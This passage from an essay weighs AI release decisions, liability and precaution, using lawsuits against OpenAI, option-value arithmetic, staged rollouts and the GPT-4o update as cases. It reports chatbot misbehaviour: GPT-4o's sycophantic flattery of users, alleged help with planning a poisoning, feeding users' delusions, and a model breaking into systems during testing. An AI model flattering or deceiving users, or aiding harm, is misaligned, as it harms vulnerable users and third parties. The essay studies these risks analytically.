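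- James Gates alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

Eight state attorneys general took a different approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state that sues over misleading claims may not have to prove what caused each death. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so its suit also concerns harm that occurs before a release.

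Oregon followed in November with a demand for at least $2.035 billion. The figure is based on how many children in the state use ChatGPT or have access to it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). It therefore reflects how many children could have been harmed. Oregon would still have to prove the amount at trial.

### What money can repair

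A successful lawsuit can pay for treatment, replace lost income and force a company to change its product. It can also reveal documents the company would never have published, but it cannot bring back Adam Raine or undo the weeks someone spent in a delusion.

Compensation is slow as well. The Observer notes that the first jury verdict holding technology companies liable for addictive design, against Meta and YouTube, came in March 2026, about 20 years into the age of social media. Settlements are quicker but usually end a case without a public finding. Character.AI, which makes role-playing chatbots, has settled with several families in this way.

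Causation may be the hardest thing to prove. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. If a chatbot raises the weekly rate of psychotic or manic signs from 0.06% to 0.07% of users, as in an earlier example, it causes one case in seven. Based on the statistics alone, the chance that it caused any particular person's signs is only about 14%, so no plaintiff could win on those figures, however many people the chatbot had harmed. Conversation logs can provide better evidence about an individual, which is one reason access to them matters so much in these lawsuits.

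The prospect of paying damages should still make companies more careful. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained that this incentive is too weak if a company may escape a lawsuit or could not pay the full cost. For example, a company might have to spend $30 million to prevent $100 million of harm. If it has a 20% chance of paying for that harm, its expected cost is $20 million, so it saves money by doing nothing. Multiplying the damages by five would correct this, but only if the company could afford them.

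Liability could also discourage a company from looking for harm. In the Florida case, OpenAI argues in part that it could not have known what the gunman intended. A company that searches fewer conversations can make that argument more often. Courts can limit this incentive by asking what a careful company would have known, and regulators can require companies to search.

### The value of waiting

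If money can't repair a harm, preventing it is worth more than a comparison of average outcomes suggests. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about developing a natural area in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If people wait a year to decide whether to build, they may learn more about the land's value and can use what they learn, which they can't do once they have built. Keeping the choice open therefore has its own value, which economists call option value or quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

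Applied to a model, let p be the probability of a serious fault, B the benefit if the model is sound and L the net loss if it is faulty. Releasing it now is worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pL.

The alternative is to wait for a test that catches a share c of faults and never raises a false alarm. If waiting reduces the value of everything that follows by a share d, then waiting is worth

(1 − d)[(1 − p)B − p(1 − c)L].

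In an invented case with p = 2%, B = 100 and d = 5%, immediate release is worth 98 − 0.02L. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 93.1, because the developer releases the model only if it is sound and then gets 95% of the benefit. Waiting is better if L is more than 245. If L were 1,000, immediate release would still have a positive average value of 78, but waiting would be worth about 15 more.

| Faults the test catches | Waiting pays if the loss exceeds |
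|---|---|
| 100% | 245 |
| 50% | about 467 |
| 22% | about 946 |
| 0% | 4,900 |

The 22% matches the average success rate on the hardest models in *AuditBench*. In the last row, the developer learns nothing by waiting, so it should delay only if the loss is large enough to justify never releasing the model. Anyone who proposes a delay should therefore say what people will learn during it.

False alarms also make waiting less attractive. If a test caught every faulty model but permanently rejected 5% of sound ones, the loss needed to justify waiting would rise from 245 to about 478. A higher starting risk makes waiting more attractive. If 10% of models were faulty, waiting for a test that made no errors would be worthwhile once the loss exceeded 45.

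For an update to an existing chatbot, B is only the improvement over the version people already have. A small improvement therefore justifies much less risk than someone's first access to a useful model. If the developer can roll the update back, L covers only the harm done before the rollback, which the detection formula estimates. If the developer has published the weights, L also includes the harm from every copy people keep using.

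### When only use reveals the harm

Waiting is pointless if people can learn about a harm only by using the model. Economists disagree about how much this weakens the case for delay.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), model a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time. They find that society should adopt the technology slowly at first, then faster as it becomes more confident that the technology is safe. If the possible damage grows with the productivity gains, society should adopt a more powerful technology more slowly. Companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt it too fast.

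Joshua Gans replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that such results depend on how people learn about harms. If they learn from use, adopting AI faster is generally better because it reveals harms and lets regulators respond. The case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

Both conditions held to some extent for the GPT-4o update. Users exposed the flattery, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. But a test for sycophancy already existed, so releasing the model was not the only way to discover the problem. Gans's argument fits new habits better, such as the growth in people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

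It also doesn't follow that everyone should get the model at once. Suppose that the developer in the invented case gives the model to 1% of users, and that this reliably reveals any fault before the others get it. For the remaining 99%, the calculation is the same as if the developer had waited for a perfect test, so the small release is better than a full one if L is more than 245. The 1% bear the risk for everyone else, which is easier to defend if they agreed to it.

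Releasing a model in stages works only if the loss grows with the number of users and the developer notices the harm. If users report only 1% of harms, a two-week stage would probably reveal nothing. If a model can help one person cause a catastrophe, or can break into other systems during a test, a small group of users may be enough to cause the whole loss.

### Benefits to many and grave harm to a few

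All these calculations add up benefits and losses regardless of who gains and who loses. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users saved one minute a week, the time saved each week would equal the lifetimes lost if 57 people died with 40 years left to live. Someone who cared only about total time would accept up to 57 such deaths every week in exchange.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines a man trapped in a television station who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a football match for millions of viewers. Scanlon thinks the man should be rescued however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint as serious as his.

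In *Comparing Harms* (1997), Alastair Norcross gives a reason to think that small benefits may sometimes outweigh deaths. A lower speed limit would save lives, yet most people accept a higher one for convenience. One answer is that each driver gains from faster travel and runs only a small risk, so the higher limit may be in everyone's interest when nobody knows who will die. Johann Frick defends this way of judging risks in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015).

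This could justify some risk to typical chatbot users, but not to people who face a much higher risk. ChatGPT could benefit users on average and still be too risky for a suicidal teenager. If a developer can identify such people, or could with reasonable effort, it should ask whether the release is in their interest too.

A chatbot may also do far more good than saving someone a minute, such as by persuading them to go to hospital in time or to call a friend on a terrible night. A fair comparison would weigh lives saved against lives lost, but a developer that tracks only complaints and retention measures neither. These benefits also don't excuse harm that a better version of the chatbot could have avoided while still providing them.

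Suzanne Adams and the children in Tumbler Ridge never agreed to any risk from ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, they were harmed as a result of conversations in which they had no part. Terms of service don't determine what a company owes to people like them. Pedestrians similarly face a risk from cars that they may never use. Societies allow driving anyway, but they license drivers, set safety standards for cars and require insurance to compensate victims.

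### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle would shift the decision further towards caution. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration's version, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage just because full scientific certainty is lacking. Applied to chatbots, the principle would have supported adding a break reminder before anyone had proved that long sessions cause harm.

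Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require a developer to prove that its product is safe. Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle rules out every option, including doing nothing, because every option has risks. Holding back ChatGPT for Teens, for example, would have left teenagers with the older version. Sunstein does accept special caution about catastrophes.

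Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would choose the option with the least bad worst case, but only if people can't assign reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they would gain from the risk, and would find the worst outcome unacceptable. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon could meet these conditions if people can get most of its other benefits from existing models. A change in a model's tone usually doesn't meet them, because the developer can measure how often the new version flatters people and compare the likely effects.

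The option-value calculation still requires a probability, and nobody has a good estimate of it for the worst risks. With B at 100 and d at 5%, waiting for a perfect test that would prevent a loss of 10,000 is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 0.05%. If experts can't say whether the chance is 0.01% or 1%, they can't use the formula to decide whether to wait, but they can use Gardiner's principle.

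### Keeping a release correctable

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. He recommended choosing technologies and designs that people can still correct after they discover a mistake.

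Users' attachment to a model can make it hard to withdraw, even when the software is easy to switch off. This happened on a small scale with GPT-4o. When OpenAI tried to replace it with a less sycophantic model, users objected so strongly that the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to Pulitzer Center. A developer could reduce this problem by testing for attachment early and telling users from the start that a model's personality may change.

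Ibo van de Poel accepts that people can't foresee every effect of a new technology. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he treats introducing one into society as an experiment and proposes 16 conditions for doing so responsibly. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 fell well short of several of them.

| Condition | The GPT-4o update |
|---|---|
| There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Not met for sycophancy, since a test had existed since 2022 |
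| The experimenter scales up deliberately, to limit harm and learn more | Weakly met: a small A/B test, then a full rollout in two days |
| The experimenter can and will stop | Mostly met: OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but went back to a version that also flattered people |
| People know that they are part of an experiment | Not met: OpenAI did not proactively announce the update |
| Vulnerable people are left out, get extra protection or benefit particularly | Not met: OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress |
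| Any harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | Undecided while the lawsuits over GPT-4o continue |

OpenAI could have met most of these conditions without understanding how the model worked.

Van de Poel also asks that people be able to influence an experiment and withdraw from it. Suzanne Adams could do neither, because she wasn't the one using ChatGPT. Outsiders like her depend on his other conditions, especially that the experimenter contains the risks as far as reasonably possible and that a democratically legitimate body approves the experiment. No such body had to approve OpenAI's update before it launched.
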